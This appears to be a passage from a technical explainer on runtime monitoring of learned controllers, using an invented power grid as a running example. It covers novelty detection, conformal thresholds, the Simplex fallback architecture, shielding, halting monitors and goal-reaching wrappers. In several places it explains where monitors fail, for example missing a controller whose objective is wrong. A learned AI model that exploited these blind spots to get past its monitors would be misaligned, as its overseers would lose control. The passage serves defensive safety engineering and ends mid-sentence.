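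Distance scores can flag a dangerous situation only if it lies far from the training data in whatever the monitor measures. The Mahalanobis distance works best when ordinary readings form one roughly elliptical cloud, so a grid with distinct summer and winter patterns may need a separate cloud for each season. Raw distances are hard to interpret for images or hundreds of sensors. As Sinha and colleagues noted, engineers often measure the distance between features that a network has extracted, but the network may have discarded the detail that was new.

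Disagreement among separately trained models is a different kind of score. The cooling trials used it as σ, the standard deviation of the predictions, and the version here is its square:

u(x) = (1/B) Σ (f_b(x) − f̄(x))²

where f_b(x) is the prediction of model b and f̄(x) is the average prediction. Suppose five networks predict the load on a line as a percentage of its limit. On an ordinary evening they predict 69, 70, 70, 70 and 71, and the score is 0.4. In the ice storm they predict 40, 60, 75, 95 and 110, and the score is 614. The average is a safe-looking 76, so a controller that used only the average would miss the warning.

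Disagreement among an ensemble of models can indicate an unfamiliar situation because plentiful training data push the models towards the same answer, while sparse data allow their answers to differ. This method assumes that the models do differ where they lack data, but models with the same design and training records can all make the same mistake. Hodge and colleagues considered such ensembles useful for testing and for lower-risk systems, but not sufficient for most safety-critical systems in operation.

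Conformal prediction can turn any score into a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Engineers compute the score for n ordinary cases that they kept out of training, and sort the results from low to high. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. A new ordinary case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and only 10 of those places are above the threshold.

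The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Grid readings break this assumption because they vary by season and each reading resembles the one before it. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits only false alarms on ordinary cases, not the number of dangerous cases the monitor misses.

### When dangerous situations are rare

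Suppose a monitor checks the hypothetical grid controller every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and 10 of those checks happen in dangerous, unfamiliar situations. The monitor detects 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks.

- Genuine alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 105,110 ≈ 1,051
- Genuine share: 9.5 / 1,060.6 ≈ 0.9%

The operators would get about three false alarms a day and a genuine one every five or six weeks. Even if the detector caught all 10 dangerous situations, fewer than 1% of alarms would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires about 11,000 ordinary cases. Readings taken every five minutes would reach that number in 38 days, but neighbouring readings are so similar that they amount to far fewer independent cases.

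Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors were independent and every dangerous situation lasted for at least two checks, there would be about 10 false alarms a year and 9 genuine ones. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a heatwave that sets off one false alarm is still there five minutes later and can set off another. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response by five minutes, which is too long when frequency is falling.

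Many benchmarks report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar cases are, so it can hide problems caused by their rarity. Hodge and colleagues argued that in safety-critical uses a low rate of missed cases is more important than a high AUROC, but warned that too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it.

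The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Three unnecessary handovers a day to the conventional rules would waste some energy in a cooling plant, but would be intolerable on a grid where the default is to disconnect customers.

### Novelty is different from incompetence

Hodge and colleagues criticised researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing. They repeated an example from McAllister and co-authors, in which a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Its networks may become very uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. Similarly, a grid's monitor could raise an alarm over an unusual pattern of demand on a public holiday, even though the controller would handle it well.

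Missing an unfamiliar situation is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues mention software that supplies a temperature in one unit when the rest of the system expects another. If a replacement sensor on the grid reported Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, a reading of 20 during a hard frost would look like a mild day. That number is common in the training data, so a monitor that checked it alone would not flag it. Checking readings individually can miss a fouled heat exchanger for the same reason.

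Competence also depends on what the controller uses a prediction for. An error of 50 MW in a demand forecast does little harm when the grid has 200 MW in reserve, but it could cause a blackout when the reserve is 20 MW. An ideal monitor would therefore estimate both how unfamiliar an input is and how much harm an error would do, but this is hard in practice. When Haider and colleagues compared several detectors for reinforcement learning, they had difficulty separating harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones. They also found that standard evaluations of detectors could be misleading, depending on how "unknown" was defined.

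### Why controllers are harder to monitor than image classifiers

For an image classifier, "unfamiliar" can mean a picture of something outside the training classes. Haider and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning has no equally clear definition. A controller deals with a sequence of situations, actions and consequences, and any of them can be new.

The controller's actions also affect its later inputs. A small error can push the grid into a slightly unusual state, where the controller makes a larger error. Each reading may look normal even when the sequence does not. A voltage 3% above or below its target is acceptable, but one that swings between those levels every few seconds suggests that the controller is making the grid unstable.

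Some changes do not appear in the current readings at all. A controller can learn to cope with an unmeasured quantity that stays constant throughout training. If that quantity later changes, the readings no longer describe the whole situation. A monitor can look for such changes by comparing the plant's response with a learned prediction:

residual = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖

where sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the action and f is a model of how the plant normally responds. Suppose opening a certain switch usually moves 20 MW onto a neighbouring line, and today it moves 60 MW. The residual is large even if both lines are still within their normal range. Hodge and colleagues describe several detectors that learn a plant's normal responses in this way. The drawback is that the monitor learns of the change only after the controller has acted.

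None of these scores shows whether the controller has the right objective. Suppose that during the cold spell the temperature, demand and line loads all stay within the ranges in the records, and only the harm from an outage is new. An input monitor would flag nothing. Measuring disagreement would also miss the problem if every model learned from the same reward, because five networks that predict undelivered energy would all favour cutting off the homes. To catch this, the monitor would need a measurement related to harm, such as indoor temperatures, or a set of models with different objectives.

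Research on detecting unfamiliar situations is better developed for images than for control. Hodge and colleagues found benchmark frameworks for image analysis but a lack of standard data sets and baselines in other fields. Few of the papers they reviewed gave running times, and even fewer gave the worst-case time, which is essential for a controller that has only seconds to act. They also cited a comparison of image detectors in which no method did best across all data sets and models.

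Newer detectors use large pretrained models. Hodge and colleagues cite one that recognised unfamiliar images close to the training data with over 90% accuracy when given only the names of the outlier classes. This method requires someone to anticipate those classes. A pretrained model may also have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar cases, which would inflate its test results, and further training on a specific task can weaken its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

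### A monitor for a power-distribution network

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) tested a monitor on simulated distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that carry power from substations to customers. A learned controller sets the generators, batteries and voltage equipment. Its reward is minus the operating cost, with penalties for breaking voltage and line limits.

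Several neural networks, called critics, predict the rewards that will follow an action. Each predicts a whole range of possible totals and their probabilities, which lets the monitor separate two kinds of uncertainty. If all the critics predict the same wide range, the outcome is hard to predict because of passing clouds or variable demand, but the situation is familiar. If each critic predicts a different range, they probably lack relevant training data. Zhang's score measures only the differences between critics:

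EU = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

where P_b is one of B predicted distributions, P* is their average, and W₂² is the average squared gap between matching percentiles. If two predictions have the same shape but are 10 units apart, each is 5 units from the average and the score is 25, however wide the two predictions are.

Zhang set the threshold using situations in which the learned controller performed badly. Zhang compared the controller with a reference policy in situations kept out of training, and classed as critical those where the controller earned much less reward or broke limits much more. These critical situations came from synthetic surges in demand, losses of solar power, price spikes and combinations of them. Zhang then computed the disagreement score for each one, chose a tolerated miss rate, ε, and set the threshold so that a share ε of the critical situations scored below it. With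 100 critical situations and ε = 0.10, about 10 would score too low to trigger a handover. When the score exceeds the threshold, an optimisation-based controller that uses an explicit model of the network takes over.

Conformal calibration on ordinary cases limits false alarms. Zhang's method instead limits missed dangers, which are the greater worry on a grid, but it needs examples of failure, and the limit applies only to failures that resemble them. Each trained system also needs its own threshold, because scores from separately trained critics are on different scales.

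The tests used two systems. The first was a realistic 20-kilovolt network with two substations. The second, which supplied the main figures, was a standard European low-voltage network with 907 connection points, 51 solar units, 102 controllable generators and 13 batteries. The controller chose 286 values at each step of a 24-hour schedule. The unfamiliar conditions included noisy or falsified sensor readings and real demand records from London households.

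The critics had almost no advantage over simpler methods at merely detecting unfamiliar conditions. Their best AUROC was 0.986, against 0.976 for a nearest-neighbour distance. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was 5.8%. This is nearly six times the rate in the base-rate example, though Zhang scored whole days rather than single decisions.

Disagreement among the critics identified harmful conditions much better than four standard novelty scores did. Across test days, its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, on a scale from −1 to 1. The novelty scores' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22, so the days they rated most unusual were, if anything, slightly less harmful. The correlation with broken limits was 0.46 for the critics' disagreement and between 0.04 and 0.11 for the novelty scores. This is direct evidence from a learned controller that novelty can be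 a poor guide to danger.

This is probably because critics predict consequences, so their predictions still agree when an input is strange but irrelevant. But they predict only the consequences included in the reward, so Zhang's monitor would also miss the harm in the cold spell.

With ε at 0.10, the optimisation-based controller took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess limit violations in critical situations. With ε at 0.20, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. The tests concentrated on unusual conditions, so there would probably be fewer handovers in an ordinary year. Still, a learned controller that is replaced this often adds little in the conditions where a grid most needs help. Zhang's scenarios changed demand, solar output, prices and sensor readings but left every line in service, so the results may not apply to an ice storm that brings lines down.

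### What a detector can learn from ordinary data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether better algorithms could solve the detection problem in general. They called detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on ordinary data approaches the best detector available to it as the amount of training data grows, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

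They proved that this is impossible when the unfamiliar data can follow any distribution at all. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same reading can occur in both ordinary and unfamiliar situations. If a share q of all cases is unfamiliar, a detector's overall error is

error = (1 − q) × false-alarm rate + q × miss rate

Suppose a fraction q of cases are unfamiliar. One ambiguous reading occurs in 20% of ordinary cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and every other reading is easy to classify. Flagging the ambiguous reading gives an error rate of 0.2(1 − q), while accepting it gives 0.5q, so flagging is better only if q is above about 29%. Ordinary training data contain no information about q, so no algorithm trained only on such data can choose correctly for every value of q.

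Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result that applies even when ordinary and unfamiliar readings never coincide. It assumes that the available detectors have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension, which neural networks of a fixed size generally have), that any given reading could be flagged by at least one of them, and that there is no fixed limit on how many different readings a detector can accept. Ordinary data always leave gaps, and the unfamiliar cases could lie in any of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUC, also called AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold does not avoid the problem.

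These theorems rule out a universal detector, but not detectors that rely on further assumptions. If familiar and unfamiliar readings do not overlap and the number of possible readings is finite, a large enough neural network can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones. Digital sensors do have a finite number of possible readings, but in practice the number is too large for this result to help much. Fifty sensors with only two possible values each have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, while a check every five minutes records only 105,120 readings a year.

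A more useful assumption is that every unfamiliar reading lies at least some known distance τ from every ordinary one. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) analysed a simple rule for this case, which accepts a reading if it is within τ of any training example and flags it otherwise. The rule never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the ordinary region. If the size of that region has a known limit, engineers can also calculate how much data will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that without such a gap, detection can remain impossible even with unlimited flexibility and no fixed limit on the amount of data. Their proof also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

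Data from ordinary operation cannot show whether an unfamiliar situation would produce readings distinct from normal ones, but better instruments can sometimes create that distinction. For example, if two thermometers in the same water normally agree to within 0.5°C, a 3°C drift in one of them will make their readings differ by much more than usual.

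## Switching to a simpler, trusted controller

When a monitor raises an alarm, another controller has to take over. In Zhang's tests this was an optimisation-based controller, and in Google's data centres it is the conventional rules. Both systems switch partly in response to signs that the learned controller has become unreliable, but those signs are hard to interpret in unfamiliar situations. Engineers can also work out which conditions the fallback controller could still recover the plant from, and have the system switch before the plant leaves those conditions. This requires a model of the plant and the fallback, but no knowledge of what the learned controller has learned or how unusual the situation is.

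### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program reorder the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then check whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

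A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether the command is right. The Simplex monitor instead checks whether the command could put the plant in a condition that the simple controller can't handle. It rejects any command that could and lets all others through, including bad ones.

Sha's real-world example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Neither controller learned its behaviour from data, so the example supports the arrangement but provides little evidence about learned controllers.

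The main controller can even be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected an imminent collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above it. The system had to predict the aircraft's path and perform a reliable recovery manoeuvre, but it did not have to determine why the pilot had stopped flying.

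The fallback can do much less than the controller it replaces, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. On the invented grid, the learned controller reroutes power and saves fuel, but the fallback might only adjust a few generators to keep lines within their limits. This narrow task makes the fallback easier to verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't need to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. That is a considerable advantage if a company retrains its controller every few months.

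*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the fallback and the monitor run correctly. Sha wanted engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it keeps working despite the faults the designers have allowed for. Engineers can protect the simple controller from corruption by putting it on its own chip, where a crash of the main operating system can't affect it.

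The fallback should also be a different kind of system from the learned controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicating a learned component gives little protection against design faults and errors that the copies share. Even a very different fallback can fail along with the learned controller if both rely on the same faulty sensor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

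### Which actions the monitor allows

A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit at that moment, but an admissible state can still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash.

The recoverable set, R, contains the admissible states from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. For a car at distance d from a wall, with a fallback that brakes at rate b, the recoverable states are those with speed

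v ≤ √(2bd)

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from about 100 kilometres an hour, but within 10 metres from only about 46 kilometres an hour.

Let F(s, a) be the set of all states that the plant might reach one step after taking action a in state s, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It measures the current state, s.
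2. The learned controller proposes an action, a.
3. The monitor uses a model of the plant to work out F(s, a).
4. If every state in F(s, a) lies in R, the system carries out a.
5. Otherwise, the fallback controller chooses the action.
6. Once the fallback has taken over, it keeps control until the plant is safe and stable, and the learned controller then resumes.

The central condition, in step 4, is

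F(s, a) ⊆ R

A plant that starts in R never breaks a limit. If the monitor accepts the learned action, the next state is in R because the monitor has checked every possible next state. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts instead, and by definition its action keeps the plant in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the plant stays in R, where every state is admissible.

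The guarantee holds for any learned controller, even one that is badly trained or pursues the wrong goal. It requires that the plant starts in R, that F includes everything that could happen, and that the fallback works as the engineers expect. It fails if even one possible outcome lies outside R, because the fallback might be unable to recover from there.

### An overloaded line

Suppose a line on the invented grid fails and its neighbour becomes overloaded. The neighbour can carry this overload for 10 minutes without damage. The fallback controller can relieve the overload by lowering one generator's output and raising another's, which takes 8 minutes.

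If t is the number of minutes since the overload began, the state is admissible while t ≤ 10. The fallback can still succeed if

t + 8 ≤ 10, so t ≤ 2

The fallback controller takes 8 minutes and must finish within 10, so the switch must come within the first 2 minutes. If the switch comes at 5 minutes, the line is still undamaged, but the fallback would finish at 13 minutes, which is 3 minutes too late.

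The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every 30 seconds, accepting another action from the learned controller at t minutes could take the plant to t + 0.5 minutes before the next check. The monitor can therefore accept an action at 1.5 minutes but must switch at 2. A monitor that checked only every five minutes, as often as the cooling controllers act, could miss the whole window. An operator who needed three minutes to understand the alarm would also miss it.

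Suppose the learned controller proposes opening a switch that would push even more power through the line, which could then carry the load for only 6 minutes. The fallback needs 8 minutes, so the monitor must reject the action at t = 0, even though the line would survive the next 30 seconds.

The calculation also depends on knowing how long the fallback takes. If it takes between 7 and 9 minutes, the calculation has to use 9, which leaves only 1 minute. If ice on a switch could extend it to 12 minutes, no state with this overload is recoverable. The monitor would then have to act before the first line fails, by rejecting any action that would leave the neighbour overloaded if that line were lost.

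The example doesn't consider the people who use the power. In the earlier cold spell, cutting off either four warehouse districts or two residential ones could keep every line and generator within its limits, so a monitor that checks only those limits would allow either choice. Simplex can stop a controller with the wrong objective from damaging the grid, but it can protect people in cold homes only if someone has written a limit that covers them.

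### Finding the recoverable set

The car has a simple formula for its recoverable set, but a power grid does not. In the explicit approach, one of two that Hobbs and colleagues distinguish, engineers work out a safe region in advance and the monitor checks whether the plant is inside it. The check is fast, but the methods for finding such regions scale badly to large systems and often produce a region much smaller than the true recoverable set, so the monitor switches earlier than it needs to.

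In the implicit approach, the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted next state. It checks that the plant stays within its limits throughout the simulation and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe. The second check is essential because the simulation doesn't show what happens after it ends. The simulation can end with a car at rest, for example, or a fixed-wing aircraft in a safe circling pattern. This approach adapts more easily when conditions change, but its forecasts become less reliable further into the future.

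Both approaches need a safety margin for what can happen between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state could move in one time step. For the overloaded line, this is the 30-second margin. A wider margin causes more frequent switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule can only be as good as the description of the fallback's recoverable set.

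The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) hands control back when the system is safe and stable. If it did so as soon as the plant re-entered R, the learned controller might push the plant back to the boundary, and the two controllers could alternate every few seconds. Repeatedly switching generators between two plans could disturb a grid more than either plan would. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the fallback stays in control until the plant meets a stricter condition for release. In the line example, that condition might be ten minutes with every line below 90% of its limit.

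The fallback's guarantees still depend on a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from the model. Engineers can include a range of uncertainty in F, but they have to choose how wide to make it. If they assume that at most one line fails at a time, the guarantee does not cover an ice storm that brings down four. The fallback's designers could easily leave such storms out of its model, just as the learned controller's designers left them out of its training data.

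### Shielding

Shielding applies the same test to each proposed action, so it can block one command from the learned controller and accept the next without a lasting handover of control. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) states the rule that an action passes only if a safety controller can handle all its possible next states. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action from that controller. Other shields remove unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses, or pick the safe action closest to the proposed one.

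A shield can keep a system safe but prevent it from doing anything useful. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a small gridworld, then placed new obstacles across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent walked into an obstacle. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collision, but the agent then stayed in place indefinitely because its policy kept selecting the same blocked move.

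The researchers' own shield simulated a few moves ahead, with its safety rule active, and temporarily revised the agent's estimates of which actions were best. When the shield looked only at the current position, the agent got caught in a loop. When it looked one step further, the agent found a way round. The shield had the locations of the new obstacles, so the test shows that a shield can correct an outdated policy when its own information is current, but not what happens when both are out of date.

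Stopping worked well in a second test, where a closed gate blocked the agent's path and opened at the third step. The agent with the simple shield waited and then took the shortest route. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been better. Whether stopping was a good default therefore depended on how long the obstruction would last, which the shield could not predict.

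Ensuring that an action is safe under every possible outcome is much harder when hazards move. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle moving at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. Their grids have only 36 or 49 cells, so a shield that ruled out all 25 would leave the agent little room to move. Similarly, a power-grid monitor that allowed for every combination of line failures might reject every action.

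### What halting can enforce

The simplest monitor can only stop the program. It tracks the program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done under other circumstances. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

The monitor can enforce only some rules. It must be able to judge each run of the program on its own. If it rejects what has happened so far, it must also reject runs that would later have put things right, because the program might stop before doing so. Any violation must also become clear after a finite number of steps.

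Computer scientists call rules that meet these requirements safety properties. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens, for example that the program never sends a message after reading a private file. The rule "every customer who pays eventually receives the service" is not a safety property. A monitor can never detect a violation of it, because the service might still arrive however long the customer has waited, and halting the program would only ensure that the customer got nothing. Schneider proved that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties.

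Monitors that work by halting a program can't enforce every safety property. Schneider considered a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since the violation is clear as soon as the limit passes. But time keeps passing after the program halts, so halting it can't prevent the violation. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting would work, because a halted program takes no more steps.

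Most limits on physical equipment resemble the version with seconds. If a monitor halts the grid controller three minutes into the overload, the line keeps heating and still reaches its limit at ten minutes. The same applies to a rule that no home may go without heating for more than four hours in freezing weather. Halting a program prevents further harm only if the program's own actions are causing it.

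In a physical system, halting helps only if the halted state is safe. Stopping the controller leaves the equipment at its last settings or sends it to a built-in default. Either outcome is a kind of fallback, with its own recoverable set. A chiller may run safely for hours on fixed settings, but an overloaded power line cannot. A train's air brake works as a default because it stops the train, not just the controller. Where no safe default exists, the monitor must switch to a fallback that can actively control the equipment.

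### A shielded controller on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) tested shielding for a learned grid controller in the Grid2Op simulator. The controller trained on a small standard network and could do nothing or disconnect a single line. Before each action, the shield simulated one step ahead and rejected the action if any line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit. According to the technical appendix, the shield replaced rejected actions with "do nothing". Each episode lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the grid collapsed.

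Malik also tested a two-level controller, in which a learned policy chose from a predefined set of network changes and the shield checked its choices. A peak loading of 1 in the table means the most heavily loaded line reached its limit.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions, 30 episodes | Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 0.92 |
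| | Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 |
| | Random actions, with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 |
| Forced line outage, 20 episodes | Learned, no shield | 50.35 | 1.21 |
| | Learned, with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 |
| | Two-level, with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 |

The shield helped in both tests. After a line outage, it more than tripled the time the learned controller kept the grid running. This result is direct evidence about a learned controller in a situation that matters for real grids, but it comes only from simulation.

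Malik claims more than this, describing safety as "independent of policy quality or training distribution". The table contradicts the claim about policy quality. In ordinary conditions, a shielded controller that chose actions at random survived for far fewer steps than a trained controller without a shield. After an outage, the shielded one-level controller still had an average peak loading of 1.14, well above the limit, while the two-level controller stayed below it. The shield rejected 23.6 actions per episode from the one-level controller but only 0.25 from the two-level one, so the two-level controller's success must have come mostly from the actions it chose.

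The shield is probably weak after an outage because its default is to do nothing, which leaves an already overloaded line overloaded. Looking one step ahead also does not satisfy the condition derived above, because the shield checks whether the next state is within the limits but not whether the grid can recover from it. In the overloaded-line example, that rule could let the learned controller continue past the 2-minute mark, because nothing would go wrong in the next step. Malik acknowledges that slowly developing overloads need a longer look-ahead.

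The claim about the training distribution is partly right. The shield has no learned parts, so it has no training distribution. But it depends on a simulator, which in these experiments modeled the same simulated grid that the controller was running. On a real grid, the model could be wrong about which lines were in service or how much power each could carry in icy conditions, so an ice storm may be as far outside the model's assumptions as it is outside the controller's training data.

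The transfer tests add little evidence for the shield. On one grid not used in training, the two-level controller survived an average of 190.2 steps over 20 episodes, with only 0.1 rejected actions on average. On a much larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the plain learned controller without a shield, so that result can't show which part of the design is responsible. Average peak loading there was 0.87 with the two-level controller and shield and 0.88 with neither.

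The tests also used few episodes. Even if a controller survives 20 episodes out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The manuscript has other signs of haste. It gives two different accounts of how the shield replaces rejected actions and still contains a drafting note about inserting the charts. The result is encouraging as a first test of one-step shielding, but grid operators would need much stronger evidence before relying on it.

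### Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe

If a monitor cannot predict the consequences of an action in an unfamiliar state, it could treat every such state as outside the recoverable set. A robotics study shows that this seemingly cautious choice has a drawback. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares several safety filters that rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of an action. Each filter hands control to a safety policy when the predicted outcome looks dangerous.

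One of the filters, UNISafe, measures disagreement within an ensemble of predictions and treats states with high disagreement as unsafe. Cao and Bansal tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They then introduced mismatches between the world model and reality, for example by delaying the model's camera images. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any method. But the robot often did not complete the task, because UNISafe kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar and switching to the safety policy until the robot stalled.

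Disagreement also missed some real dangers. In a simpler test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's predictions were all wrong in the same way, so they still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's alternative is to adjust the filter's caution according to how wrong the world model has recently been. At each step, the filter calculates a residual, the distance between the world model's prediction and the state inferred from new observations. Recent errors determine a radius, q. The filter then looks at every state z within that distance of the next prediction, ẑ, and uses the lowest safety value, V(z), that it finds:

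V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

Suppose the predicted next state has a safety value of 0.5, and the filter intervenes at 0.15 or below. If the model has been accurate, q is small and the lowest value nearby might be 0.4, so the robot carries on. If the model has been making large errors, q is larger and the lowest value nearby might be 0.05, so the safety policy takes over.

The filter uses adaptive conformal prediction to set the radius, q, from a percentile of past errors. It starts with a target of 20% of errors exceeding the radius. In the simulated arm tests, each error that exceeds the radius raises the percentile by 4 points, for example from the 80th to the 84th, and each error within the radius lowers it by 1 point. A fixed upper limit on q stops the filter from considering states so distant that they make no physical sense.

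In the slippery area, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time. On the simulated arm, the method completed the task more often than any other filter when the world model did not match reality. It had more failures than UNISafe but far fewer than the other two filters. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the method rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. However, these tests replayed recorded movements, so they could not show whether any of the filters would have made the robot stall.

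The method has no formal safety guarantee. It reacts only after errors appear, so it would be too late to help if the first error were disastrous. The safety policy is also learned, and is trained inside the same world model, so it lacks the independence that Simplex requires of its fallback.

Stalling can also do more harm on a grid than in a robot arm. Cao and Bansal reasonably count an unfinished task as less serious than a broken vase, because the robot can try again. If a grid's default were to disconnect customers whenever conditions looked unfamiliar, a stall would mean a blackout, probably during a storm.

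### A guarantee of reaching the goal

Some fallback methods address stalling. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that is slower or less efficient but known to reach a specified goal. At each step, the wrapper decides which of the two will act. It needs only the learned policy's critic, which predicts future reward from the current state, and not a model of the plant.

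The wrapper remembers a reference value from the critic, v†, and chooses as follows:

1. If the system is already at the goal, the fallback acts.
2. If the critic's current value is at least v† + ν, where ν is a fixed minimum improvement, the learned policy acts and the current value becomes the new v†.
3. Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with a probability that can start as high as 1 but shrinks over time.
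4. In all other cases, the fallback acts.

The guarantee holds because the learned policy can act only finitely many times. Suppose the critic's value starts at −300 and can never exceed 0. Each use of step 2 raises v† by at least ν, so step 2 can occur at most 300/ν times. The probabilities in step 3 shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so random choices of the learned policy eventually stop as well. From then on, only the fallback acts, and it takes the system to the goal.

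In Schneider's terms, this is a guarantee that something good will eventually happen, which a monitor that only halts could never enforce. The wrapper can provide it because its fallback acts instead of just halting. But this can take a long time. With the threshold of about 0.0155 that the researchers used for a simulated pendulum, the limit in the example above is more than 19,000 uses of the learned policy, while a test episode lasted only 200 steps.

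Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, using learned policies from early, middle and late stages of training. When the wrapper was set to limit the learned policy's influence, the system reached the goal in all 100 trials of every test. With an early pendulum policy that never reached the goal by itself, the wrapper did so by using the fallback for about 90% of its actions. When the wrapper was set to rely almost entirely on the same policy, the system reached the goal in time in only 2% of trials.

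The wrapper could reach the goal and still perform poorly. In a task where an underwater vehicle had to avoid a contaminated zone, the fallback alone scored an average of −660. With an early learned policy, the wrapper scored −1,889, much worse than the fallback alone. With a well-trained policy, it scored −498, better than either the fallback or the learned policy alone.

As Malaniya and colleagues state, the wrapper doesn't prevent a system from breaking safety limits on the way to its goal. On the invented grid, the goal might be to have every customer connected and every line below its limit. The wrapper could guarantee that the grid would eventually reach this state, but a line might burn out before then. The grid would need a separate shield to prevent that.

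This approach also assumes that engineers already have a fallback that can reach the goal from any starting point. A textbook controller may be enough for a pendulum. But a grid that has lost several lines in an ice storm may not have enough working lines to reconnect everyone, whichever controller is in charge. The engineers would then have to choose a more modest goal and decide which customers to leave without power.

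## Building caution into the learned objective

Monitors and fallback controllers sit outside the learned system and do not correct a wrong objective. Another approach makes the system uncertain about its objective, so that it acts cautiously where its candidate objectives conflict.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagined an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that optimizes this reward as written may later drive into lava.

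Inverse reward design assumes only that Alice wrote a reward that works well in the training environment. The robot then reasons as follows:

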